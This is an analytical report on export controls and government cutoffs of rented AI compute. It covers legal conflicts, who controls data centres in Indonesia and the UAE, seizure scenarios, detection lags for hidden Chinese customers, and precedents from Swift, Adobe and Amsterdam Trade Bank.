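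| EU Blocking Statute | Complying with a foreign law in the annex | National fines, up to €500,000 in Germany; the termination may be void |
| Chinese anti-sanctions law | Carrying out foreign measures against Chinese companies | Lawsuits, frozen assets and lost business in China |
| Emergency requisition | Refusing to hand over a site | Loss of the site; possible prosecution of local staff |

Suppose an American provider is helping its German subsidiary serve a sanctioned customer that pays $10 million a year, and that the EU has added the American measure to its annex. After a year, the American civil penalty could reach $20 million. If the subsidiary cut the customer off instead, the German fine would be at most about $0.6 million. If these sums were all that mattered, the provider would keep serving the customer only if it thought a German fine for stopping was more than 30 times as likely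 as an American penalty for continuing.

Damages could narrow the gap, because a customer that loses its computer systems may lose far more than it paid for them, but the prospect of prison widens it. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq points out in *Defending Justice* (2025) that EU countries apply the statute unevenly. A provider may therefore doubt that its local authority would fine it at all.

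A provider in this position will usually try to avoid choosing. It can ask one government for a licence, hand the customer over to a local partner, or suspend the service while its lawyers negotiate. Microsoft's dispute with an Indian oil company in 2025 roughly followed this pattern.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a large refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat and thousands of filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU adopted a package of sanctions against Russia that put Nayara under an asset freeze, citing Rosneft's stake and Nayara's role in generating Russian oil revenue. Nayara replied that it was an Indian company under Indian law.

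*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes what followed. Shippers and insurers backed away from Nayara, and its refinery reportedly cut production. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and the rest of its office software. Indian newspapers reported that Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, to get its staff back online.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that the company had acted without notice although neither American nor Indian law required it to act. It argued that Microsoft was applying European law in a country where that law had no force. The Indian government similarly said that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions".

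Microsoft restored all the services shortly before a scheduled hearing. It said only that it was in discussions with the EU about keeping them running. The episode had lasted less than two weeks, and Nayara was still on the EU's list.

Nobody has explained publicly why the service came back. Christakis found no evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off or to reconnect it, and no published licence or letter of reassurance. The EU may have told Microsoft privately that office software was not an "economic resource" after all. Microsoft may have rearranged its operations so that no European staff or subsidiary took part. It may also have wanted to avoid a ruling in Delhi, or a quarrel with the government of one of its largest markets. If the EU gave its consent, Indian pressure may have had little effect. If Microsoft reconnected Nayara without that consent, a host country's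 court can undo a cutoff just by scheduling a hearing.

Christakis thinks the talks with the EU and the lawsuit both contributed to Microsoft's decision to restore Nayara's service, which seems the most likely explanation. He also thinks Microsoft first suspended the service out of caution, because a company with shared code and European support staff can most easily avoid a violation by stopping everything and checking what the law requires afterwards. A provider that has acted on a cautious reading of the law can reverse its decision as soon as it finds a more convenient reading. Microsoft could not have done so as easily if the EU had ordered it by name to disconnect Nayara.

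India refused to recognise the sanctions, but it has no equivalent of the EU statute, so the refusal did not itself expose Microsoft to a penalty. Microsoft risked an injunction, damages and the loss of some political goodwill. The dispute was also over an email service, which Microsoft could restore with little risk that Nayara would do anything dangerous with it, and the EU had no obvious reason to insist that it stay cut off. A government that had cut off a training run on security grounds would probably push harder to keep the cutoff in place.

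### Who owns, runs and guards the chips

A host government that can't persuade the provider to keep the machines running may be able to run them without the provider's help. How easily depends on the site.

| | Provider's own region abroad (Oracle in Batam) | Local company's data centre (Indosat) | State-backed campus (Stargate UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Oracle | Indosat | Probably G42 |
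| Who runs the machines | Oracle, largely from a distance | Indosat | G42 and American partners, in unpublished shares |
| Who guards the building | Probably the landlord, DayOne | Indosat or its landlord | Emirati companies and the Emirati state |
| What an American order stops at once | Any customer's account | Nothing on the site | OpenAI's use of the site |
| What the host needs to keep the chips working | A takeover, then new software and staff | Indosat's refusal to comply | G42's refusal to comply |

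Batam is the only site where the host government would have to seize anything. At the other two, a company that answers to the host government already has the passwords and the keys to the building.

The Gulf arrangement is the most important of the three because of its planned size, and its terms have changed several times. In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced that G42 would build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers were to use the computing power. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that, under preliminary terms, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies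 operating there.

These terms did not settle who would control the machines. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted at the time that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it to the Americans, and that its role in managing chips it did not own was unclear. The article added that Gulf states might one day "even try to seize control of the chips". Some commentators proposed data embassies, in which American law would govern the data stored at a site in the Gulf. This would give an American company a better claim in court, but Emiratis would still guard the site.

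In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended in January 2026 that the department publish the requirements.

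Deliveries were slow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 by July, when Washington stopped requiring licences for the company. The article says this gave G42 "near-unfettered access" to American technology, and that the earlier security conditions, including limits on remote use from China, ended with the licences. The rule of 19 November has since restored a limit on large rentals to Chinese companies.

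The July rule is narrower than "near-unfettered" suggests. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips for the UAE still need a licence unless everyone who receives and uses them is an Emirati government agency or an approved company. The approved companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, along with those firms' subsidiaries. Other state-owned Emirati companies do not qualify automatically. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

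Washington therefore has a date on which it can stop new deliveries by doing nothing. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company, mostly owned by American investors. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that in July G42 was considering selling shares to such investors. If G42 reincorporated in the United States, American sanctions would bind it wherever it operated, and the first of the six conditions for a cutoff would be much easier to meet. But the campus would stay in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42 today, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he would be unlikely to let an American court decide who enters the campus.

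Saudi Arabia has less favourable terms because the July rule did not cover it. Humain's purchases still need licences, so Washington can set conditions on each shipment, which it has largely given up doing in Abu Dhabi. The published Saudi terms deal more with chip quantities and investment than with control over sites. Humain is raising an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and plans more than six gigawatts in the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

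### Powers to take over a site

Many governments can take private property in an emergency. British ministers can make emergency regulations, lasting 30 days at a time, that let them requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation. Malaysia's emergency ordinance of January 2021, issued during the pandemic, let the authorities take temporary possession of land, buildings and movable property, and made it an offence to refuse. That ordinance has lapsed, but the government could issue a similar one in a day.

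A German case gives an idea of how a host government can take control of a foreign-owned business. In September 2022 Germany put Rosneft's German subsidiaries, which held stakes in three refineries, under a state trustee. Rosneft remained the owner but lost control. The refineries kept running because the staff were local and the government could find other crude oil.

In September 2025 a Dutch minister used a 1952 law to stop Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, from moving assets or replacing managers without permission, and a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, where the company finished most of its chips. European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and in November the minister suspended the order. The Dutch government had controlled the company's headquarters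 for seven weeks but could not make the factory in China deliver chips.

An American company's cloud region abroad has the same weakness as Nexperia. The building and chips are in the host country, but much of the software that runs them and most of the people who understand it are elsewhere.

### What a seizure would yield

The host would gain the chips, the power supply, the cooling equipment and whatever data it could read, which would probably be little. Cloud providers normally encrypt stored files, and the host couldn't read them if the keys were abroad or disappeared when the machines lost power. The provider's engineers could also erase keys and model weights remotely within minutes of hearing about the takeover. To prevent this, the host would have to cut the site's outside connections first, and many of the provider's own systems would then stop working.

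Model weights could be the most valuable thing on the site. If OpenAI runs its models in Abu Dhabi, a copy of the weights must be on machines there. Just Security warns that protecting weights in the Gulf may become harder now that the US government has less visibility and legal authority. A host that failed to get the weights could still run openly available models on the chips.

Standard Nvidia servers work with software that anyone can download, so a competent local team could wipe them and start again. Amazon and Google also use chips they designed themselves, which would be far less useful without the companies' software. As a rough guess, a host with good engineers might have the first few thousand Nvidia chips working in a few weeks, and a site the size of Batam in several months. At Indosat or G42, the staff already run the machines, so there would be little or no delay.

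After that, the chips would wear out slowly. At the failure rate calculated earlier from Meta's figures, at most about 8 per cent a year, the share still working would be:

after one year: 0.92  
after two years: 0.92² ≈ 0.85  
after three years: 0.92³ ≈ 0.78

The chips would fall behind newer ones faster than they broke. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of the H100, which came out roughly two years earlier. A host that seized new H100s would therefore have, about two years later, 0.85 ÷ 2.3, or about 37 per cent, of the compute of the same number of new chips. The gain from a seizure would probably last about two years for training advanced models. It could last several years longer for running finished models, unless the cooling or networking failed and the host could not get parts.

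Russia's experience with aircraft also suggests that a host country can keep using foreign equipment after losing the supplier's support. In 2022 it kept more than 400 planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies, after Western sanctions had ended the leases and cut off spare parts. Russian airlines were still flying many of them years later, with parts from other aircraft or from unofficial importers. Data centres can probably cope with a lack of spare parts better than planes can, because a failed chip only slows the work.

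Two years is much longer than a training run. Barnett estimates that the site in Batam is large enough to train a frontier model, so a single successful seizure could give the host enough compute for one. The host would still need researchers who could train it, and few countries have many of them.

A host that seized the chips would also lose its future supply of chips and much of its foreign investment. Malaysia would risk a great deal for hardware that newer chips will outperform in two years. But the threat to withhold new chips only deters a host that still expects to receive them. If Washington ordered Oracle to close the whole Batam site and banned new chips for Indonesia, the Indonesian government would have idle machines on its territory and little left to lose by using them. If Washington instead ordered Oracle to suspend one customer, Oracle would keep paying rent and serving everyone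 else, and Indonesia would have much less reason to intervene. A government ordering a cutoff should therefore keep the order narrow if it wants to avoid a seizure.

Of the three recurring cases, a European government that had lost its American cloud would have the strongest motive to take over a data centre on its soil but the least to gain, because its ministries need working email and databases more than they need chips. Malaysia or Indonesia would have to seize a site to benefit a Chinese company, which is hard to imagine, and they are more likely to enforce the American rule half-heartedly. The UAE has the most to gain, and the state-backed company there would only have to keep operating as before.

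### The strikes on Gulf data centres

A crisis can also destroy the compute before any government decides whether to cut it off. War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

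In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the war, warned that Iran and its allies might treat data centres as they had treated oil facilities.

AWS's customers in the Gulf lost their compute for longer than most cutoff plans would require, and Washington could not choose whom to spare. Many were presumably businesses and public bodies in friendly countries. In such a war, the United States would not much want to cut off the UAE, which had supported it, so its legal power over the campus would be of little use. An order aimed at a site in the Gulf would also not affect a customer that had already moved its work out of the region to escape the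 missiles.

The UAE has continued to build. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, are complete. But Reuters' sources expect most of the remaining campus to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. These measures would protect the chips from Iranian drones, but they would also make it harder for the United States to disable the chips by force if an Emirati government refused to give them up.

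## How long it takes to find the user

A government can cut off a user only after learning that the user exists, and a rack of rented chips looks the same no matter who has logged in. The delay before access stops has three parts: the detection lag, which lasts until the government learns of the use; the decision, which lasts until an official signs an order; and the execution, which lasts until access ends.

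For the Fable 5 order of June 2026, the three parts took about three days in total, counting from the model's release. But Anthropic had launched the model publicly and Amazon's researchers were already testing it, which gave an early warning that a company quietly renting chips in Johor would not.

A government with a latent plan can decide on a cutoff and carry it out faster by drafting the order and rehearsing it with providers, but these steps don't help it find the user faster. That requires someone to watch the market before the crisis, and the provider is usually best placed to do it.

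### What a provider can see

For a small account, a provider may have only an email address and a card number. But a customer renting thousands of chips negotiates with a sales team, signs a contract and often pays a deposit, so the provider knows who signed. The provider still needs a know-your-customer check to verify who the customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks have long had to run these checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers, along with reports on large training runs, but it had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

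Ownership is the hardest part to verify. Company registers in many countries list directors but not the people or firms that ultimately control the company, and a payment from a local bank account looks normal even if the money came from elsewhere.

Providers know precisely how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that cloud access can therefore seem easier to trace than shipped chips. The provider could also, in principle, revoke access in real time.

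Tan reports that providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. A provider that rents out whole servers may let the customer control the operating system, in which case the provider sees little beyond power use and network traffic.

Power use and data traffic between chips give some indication of whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. In a training run, thousands of chips work near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips that run a finished model are usually busier at some hours than others, and exchange less data. But a large scientific simulation can look much like training, and a customer can disguise the pattern. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how governments could check each other's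 promises not to conduct large training runs. They expect power use and similar measures to be unreliable against a state that is trying to deceive the inspectors. Inspectors would do better if they could briefly see the code, since they would then have correctly labelled examples to compare with.

The November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, so a provider that doesn't inspect the work may have little more than the customer's word that its chips are recommending videos and not training a language model.

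Scher and Thiergart also discuss compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records what its chips have done and lets a verifier rerun a sample of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The records would have to be nearly complete. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If the operator could account for 80 per cent of them, the remaining 4.3 million would almost be enough to run 2,300 chips for the full 90 days.

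Scher and Thiergart also suggest an approach that would not require monitoring. A provider could rent chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer text requests, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would suit customers that want to run models, and the provider would not have to read their data.

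### Users who stay out of sight

A customer that expects a cutoff can rent through intermediaries, hide its ownership behind other companies or divide its work among several providers. It can also choose where to rent. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, the users Washington would most want to find already rent in places where finding them takes longer.

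Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted considered the possibility of a customer splitting a sensitive job across about ten clusters. The level of use that triggers a closer look would then have to be about ten times lower. The November rule's threshold is about 333 Blackwell B200 chips, so anyone with about 33, or roughly four standard servers, would get a closer look. Many university laboratories and start-ups use that much. To link the separate accounts, providers would also have to compare payment details, access times and patterns of use across customers, nearly all of whom would be doing nothing wrong.

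### INF Tech and Tencent

Anyone involved in the sale could easily have identified INF Tech. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the server maker Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the chips. Installation in Jakarta was under way in October 2025. The Journal made the arrangement public in November, within about a month of the installation and possibly before INF Tech had trained anything there.

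The arrangement was lawful, so Indosat had no reason to warn anyone. None of the parties was on the Entity List, and under BIS's 2009 view the rental needed no licence. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation.

Washington then took about a year to act. By the November rule's deadline for existing services, INF Tech could have had its chips for about 15 months, long enough for five 90-day training runs. This delay is weak evidence of how fast Washington could act in a crisis, because for most of that year its policy was not to restrict such rentals.

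Tencent was harder to identify. When Datasection announced its deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips, it described the user only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". Stocktwits, citing Barron's, says a person familiar with the matter learned of Tencent's involvement through business dealings in Japan. Wccftech quotes a Financial Times report that valued the contracts with this customer at more than $1.2 billion and said Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party.

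Newspapers named Tencent as the customer in December 2025, which Tan gives as the date of the deal, but Datasection had already won the contracts and the deals were already public. Tan also describes all 15,000 chips as B200s, but probably only about a third were, because Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report an order of 10,000 newer B300s for Sydney. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) notes that this arrangement was lawful too, despite its title.

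In both cases, journalists found the user by talking to people. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect whistleblowers and interviews to be among the more effective ways of checking what a data centre is doing. Public documents also help. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies that have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, a count that seems to come from a Reuters search of Chinese tender notices in 2024. But a government can't decide when a leak will happen, and the reporters may have missed other rentals of the same size.

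### Megaspeed

The dates in the Megaspeed case are clearer, because the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published them in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

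BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, between 23 and 35 months after the investigation began and about 17 months after the visit. These figures exclude the time it took to detect the suspicious activity, which is unknown because Commerce has not said when the activity started.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce stopped its own inquiry at prosecutors' request, so part of the wait had nothing to do with finding the user. It also reports that no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. Prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court, and they may prefer to leave a suspect undisturbed while they collect it. In a crisis, a government would have to choose between pursuing the criminal case and cutting off the suspect's access.

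Huang has since left the company. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations there continue. So 17 months after visiting the company together, the two governments were still unsure whether anyone had committed a crime.

Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS's view at the time was that the rentals needed no licence. Sending the chips to China would have needed one, as would selling them to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Greenberg Traurig dates the latter requirement to November 2023.

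Nvidia's response is probably the best guide to how fast a supplier can act against an identified customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records, without waiting for a listing or a charge. But this did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

### How much the export-control agency can check

BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, and one officer posted abroad covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In 2023 it completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Congress has since raised the agency's budget, so it may now complete more checks.

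Those 1,500 checks covered every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once a year would have used 8 per cent of them. Like a chip's location report, a visit to Indosat's site in Jakarta would have revealed nothing about INF Tech unless the inspector also asked for the customer contracts.

BIS does find smugglers. According to the joint statement, six investigations under the Trump administration have led to charges against 17 defendants accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. But prosecutors usually bring such charges after the chips have left. These cases are better evidence that the United States can punish evasion than that it can stop a particular user in time.

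### What is left of a training run

Suppose a customer starts a 90-day training run. The sender takes 45 days to notice and 14 to decide, and the provider needs one day to carry out the order:

90 − (45 + 14 + 1) = 30 days, or a third of the run

The customer has by then had 60 days of computing. A B200 chip can perform 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. For 2,300 chips, about as many as INF Tech rents:

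2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about half the compute that outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. INF Tech's chips are a slightly faster version, which would raise the total by about a tenth.

The table varies the delay for the same 2,300 chips and the same 90-day run.

| Situation | Detection, decision, execution (days) | Share of the run left | Operations before the cutoff |
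|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 45, 14, 1 | 33% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Order drafted in advance | 45, 1, 1 | 48% | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Foreign provider takes three weeks to comply | 45, 14, 21 | 11% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Slower detection | 75, 14, 1 | 0% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Known customer, order drafted in advance | 0, 1, 1 | 98% | 3.6 × 10²³ |

Preparing the order helps, but it cannot prevent more than half of this run, because the first 45 days pass before anyone detects it. Cutting the detection lag by 15 days would prevent slightly more of the run than all the preparation in the second row.

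The length of the training run matters as much as the delay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in less than two months on 2,048 older Nvidia chips. With a 60-day delay, a cutoff would have come after that run had ended. V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,300 B200s could perform in under three weeks. Tan is probably right that INF Tech has far too few chips to train a model that competes with today's best, but it has enough to train a new model of the kind that surprised Washington two years ago.

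With the 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia, the 90-day run in the example would take less than six days. ByteDance would more likely spend the full 90 days training a much larger model, in which case it would have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations by day 60. ByteDance's size also makes it easier to notice, so a 45-day detection lag is less plausible for it than for a start-up.

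The share of the training run left at the cutoff overstates what the sender gains, because the customer may have kept a recent checkpoint and could resume from it elsewhere. If the customer could find only 500 similar chips, the remaining 30 days of training would take about 138 days. The cutoff would then delay the model by about three and a half months but not prevent it.

Once the training run is finished, a cutoff can no longer keep the model from the customer, who can copy the weights to another country within minutes. A sender can order the provider to delete its own copy, but cannot confirm that the customer has deleted every other copy. If the customer publishes the weights, others can run the model too. A sender that acts on day 91 can still keep the customer from training the next model on those chips.

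### When the delay matters less

Some users need compute every day. Suppose an army uses rented chips to run models that analyse satellite images during a 180-day campaign. If the sender again needs 60 days to find and stop it, the army loses the service for the remaining 120 days. Analyses from the second month are of little use in the fifth, so the army cannot store up the benefit as a developer can with a finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives both training and running models as reasons for its November rule, which it says concerns computing power for advanced models that could support weapons development or cyber-espionage.

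An army that lost its rented chips could replace them more easily than a developer in the middle of a large training run, because it could spread copies of a model over several small providers. The country imposing the cutoff would have to find each copy, with a new detection lag each time. A careful army would also avoid running a campaign on chips its opponent could cut off. A cutoff would probably work best in the first weeks after the order, and against an army that had not expected a conflict.

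There is no detection lag when the target is a known customer. Washington does not have to search for a European ministry that uses Microsoft's cloud, because FOTI's researchers could find the contracts in public procurement notices. It does not have to search for OpenAI's use of Stargate UAE either. For such targets, the only delay is the time needed to decide on the cutoff and carry it out, which a prepared sender could reduce to a day or two.

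A sender that knows the customer may still stop a training run late, because the crisis may begin partway through it. If the crisis begins at a random moment in a 90-day run, an average of 45 days remain. A sender with a two-day delay would therefore stop slightly less than half of the run on average, rather than the 98 per cent in the table.

### Whether the new due diligence helps

An honest supplier that runs the ownership checks required by the November rule will find the user before the use starts. Aivres knew about INF Tech before Indosat bought the chips, so today somebody in that chain would have to apply for a licence before shipping them. Datasection would have to check beyond the third party through which it dealt with Tencent. Members of Tang and Tran's working group considered such a system "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the government can require exporters to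 ensure that users are screened and records can be audited.

But the supplier sees the results of due diligence before BIS does. If a Malaysian operator finds that a customer is Chinese and turns it away, BIS may never hear about it, and the customer can try another operator. BIS learns names mainly when companies apply for licences, file the reports that the rule requires for some exports, or answer requests for records. It could request records much more widely than before, but it would need staff to read them.

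Every operator that wants to keep serving a large Chinese customer has to apply by 17 February 2027, so the deadline could produce an unusually useful list. Some operators may hesitate, because an application might give BIS evidence for its contestable claims about earlier deployments.

It is too early to measure the effect of the new checks, but an older rule gives some reason for doubt. Since November 2023, sellers have needed to know whether a buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, yet BIS still spent much of the next three years investigating Megaspeed. The new checks will probably shorten the lag most for large companies that rent under their own names, such as ByteDance. They will do less about customers that fall below the threshold or lie well. Users that hide their identity are also more likely than most to be ones a government would want to stop in a crisis.

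## What past cutoffs of finance, software and cloud services show

No government is publicly known to have ordered a provider to cut off rented AI chips during a crisis. The closest evidence comes from banking, office software and ordinary cloud services, where foreign customers have lost access several times since 2012. Christakis calls government-driven cutoffs of digital services rare and narrow, so there are few cases to learn from, and they differ a good deal.

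### Iranian banks and Swift

Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks but does not hold or move the money. A bank without Swift can still pay a foreign bank, but it has to send the instructions in a slower, less secure way and find a partner willing to accept them.

On 15 March 2012 the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of financial messaging services to Iranian banks already under EU sanctions, with effect from the same day. Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect the banks on Saturday 17 March at 16:00 GMT, and called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". About 30 banks lost access, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). The banks had only two days' notice of the date, but they had expected to be cut off. In February a US Senate committee had backed sanctions against Swift itself,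 and Swift had said that it would act as soon as EU law was clear.

Iran partly worked around the loss of Swift with cash, barter and gold. Turkey exported about $6.5 billion of gold to Iran in 2012, much of it in effect payment for natural gas. Many of the disconnected banks rejoined Swift in early 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and the EU took them off its sanctions list. It is hard to say how much the disconnection contributed to that agreement, because an EU oil embargo and new American banking sanctions hit Iran in the same months.

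The second disconnection had a weaker legal basis. President Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored the last of the American sanctions on 5 November. This time the EU opposed the sanctions, and its Blocking Statute forbade European companies to comply with them. Washington told Swift that it expected compliance and might otherwise sanction it, as Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports. Swift announced on 5 November that it would suspend some Iranian banks, and planned to disconnect them that weekend, according to Gulf News' *Iran cut off from SWIFT banking system*.

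Swift still says only that it suspended Iranian banks in 2018 for the "stability and integrity" of the financial system, and does not mention American sanctions. It has not reported reconnecting them. Euromoney reported that within weeks Iran was looking for alternatives, including a state-backed cryptocurrency. The suspension did not get Iran to negotiate on American terms, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what the nuclear agreement had allowed.

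The 2018 Swift cutoff is the more useful precedent for compute. Washington had no direct authority over Swift, a Belgian cooperative whose own law weighed against the cutoff, and got its way by threatening it. But Swift was unusually exposed to such a threat because it cannot operate without American banks. An Indonesian telecoms company that wants more Nvidia chips is also exposed, but less so, because it could operate without them.

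### Adobe in Venezuela

In August 2019 Trump ordered a freeze on the property of Venezuela's government. Two months later Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate their accounts on 29 October. Adobe said the order prohibited almost all dealings between American companies and people in Venezuela (PetaPixel, 2019).

The order was narrower than that. It blocks the Venezuelan government and anyone the government owns or controls, but Americans may otherwise deal with the country and its people, according to the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2023). Engadget (2019) noted that commentators already suspected Adobe had read the order too broadly.

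Adobe may still have had a reason for caution. The order covers anyone who acts for the Venezuelan government, including people who are not on any official list. To comply and keep its other customers, Adobe would have had to find out which freelance designers worked for a ministry, and a monthly subscription does not cover the cost of that research. Its enterprise customers, whom it presumably knew better, kept their licences throughout.

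Adobe received a US licence to keep serving Venezuela at about the time it was due to close accounts there. It promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days, starting on 28 October. Customers had three weeks' notice and the licence arrived around the deadline, so Christakis's description of an immediate, country-wide loss of the software seems too strong. It is unclear how many people lost access.

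### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) was a small Dutch bank with about 23,000 private account holders. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) reports that the Russian bank Alfa-Bank held 78 per cent of its shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United Kingdom sanctioned Alfa-Bank on 24 March, and the United States sanctioned both Alfa-Bank and ATB on 6 April. The EU froze the assets of ATB's ultimate owners but did not sanction the bank itself.

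*Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank (DNB) to the finance minister, says that the British and American measures each came with a 30-day transition period. Many of Amsterdam Trade Bank's suppliers did not wait that long. VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* reports that Microsoft took the bank's computer systems offline eight days before the bankruptcy. The shutdown came only eight days after the American listing. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw cloud storage, and American software companies said they would end their licences on 6 May.

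Other banks also cut ATB off quickly. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts and that many others refused its payments. A technology supplier also cut ATB's link to the European payment system. ATB had been looking for a buyer, but the deal fell through on the evening of 21 April. The next day it asked a court to declare it bankrupt, although its assets still exceeded its debts.

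The court-appointed trustees then found that they could not read the bank's records, because these were on Microsoft's servers. They created a foundation outside the sanctioned group to hold the data. Amazon agreed to hand over 44 terabytes, according to Computable. Microsoft refused. It regarded the foundation as a blatant attempt to get round the sanctions and told the trustees to ask the authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer expected that to take at least six months.

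On 3 May a judge in Amsterdam gave Microsoft 48 hours to open the records or face a penalty of €10 million a day, up to €100 million. He thought Microsoft ran little risk of breaking sanctions by obeying. VBK's commentary raises the possibility that Microsoft deliberately waited for a judgment so it could justify itself to the authorities afterwards. OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022), which specifically allowed companies to wind down their dealings with ATB, came on 5 May, almost two weeks after the bank failed.

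It is impossible to isolate how much Microsoft or any other supplier contributed to ATB's failure, because they all left at about the same time. Computable attributes the failure to Microsoft and Amazon, but Amazon had only given notice. In its bankruptcy filing, ATB complained about banks that refused its payments as well as about software. A bank that cannot pay anyone would probably have failed even if its email had kept working.

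The trustees also argued that Microsoft could lawfully have served ATB for a month after the American listing. That argument may be incomplete, because the EU's freeze on ATB's owners gave Microsoft's Irish subsidiary a separate legal concern. But Microsoft kept serving ATB for weeks under that freeze and stopped only after Washington listed the bank.

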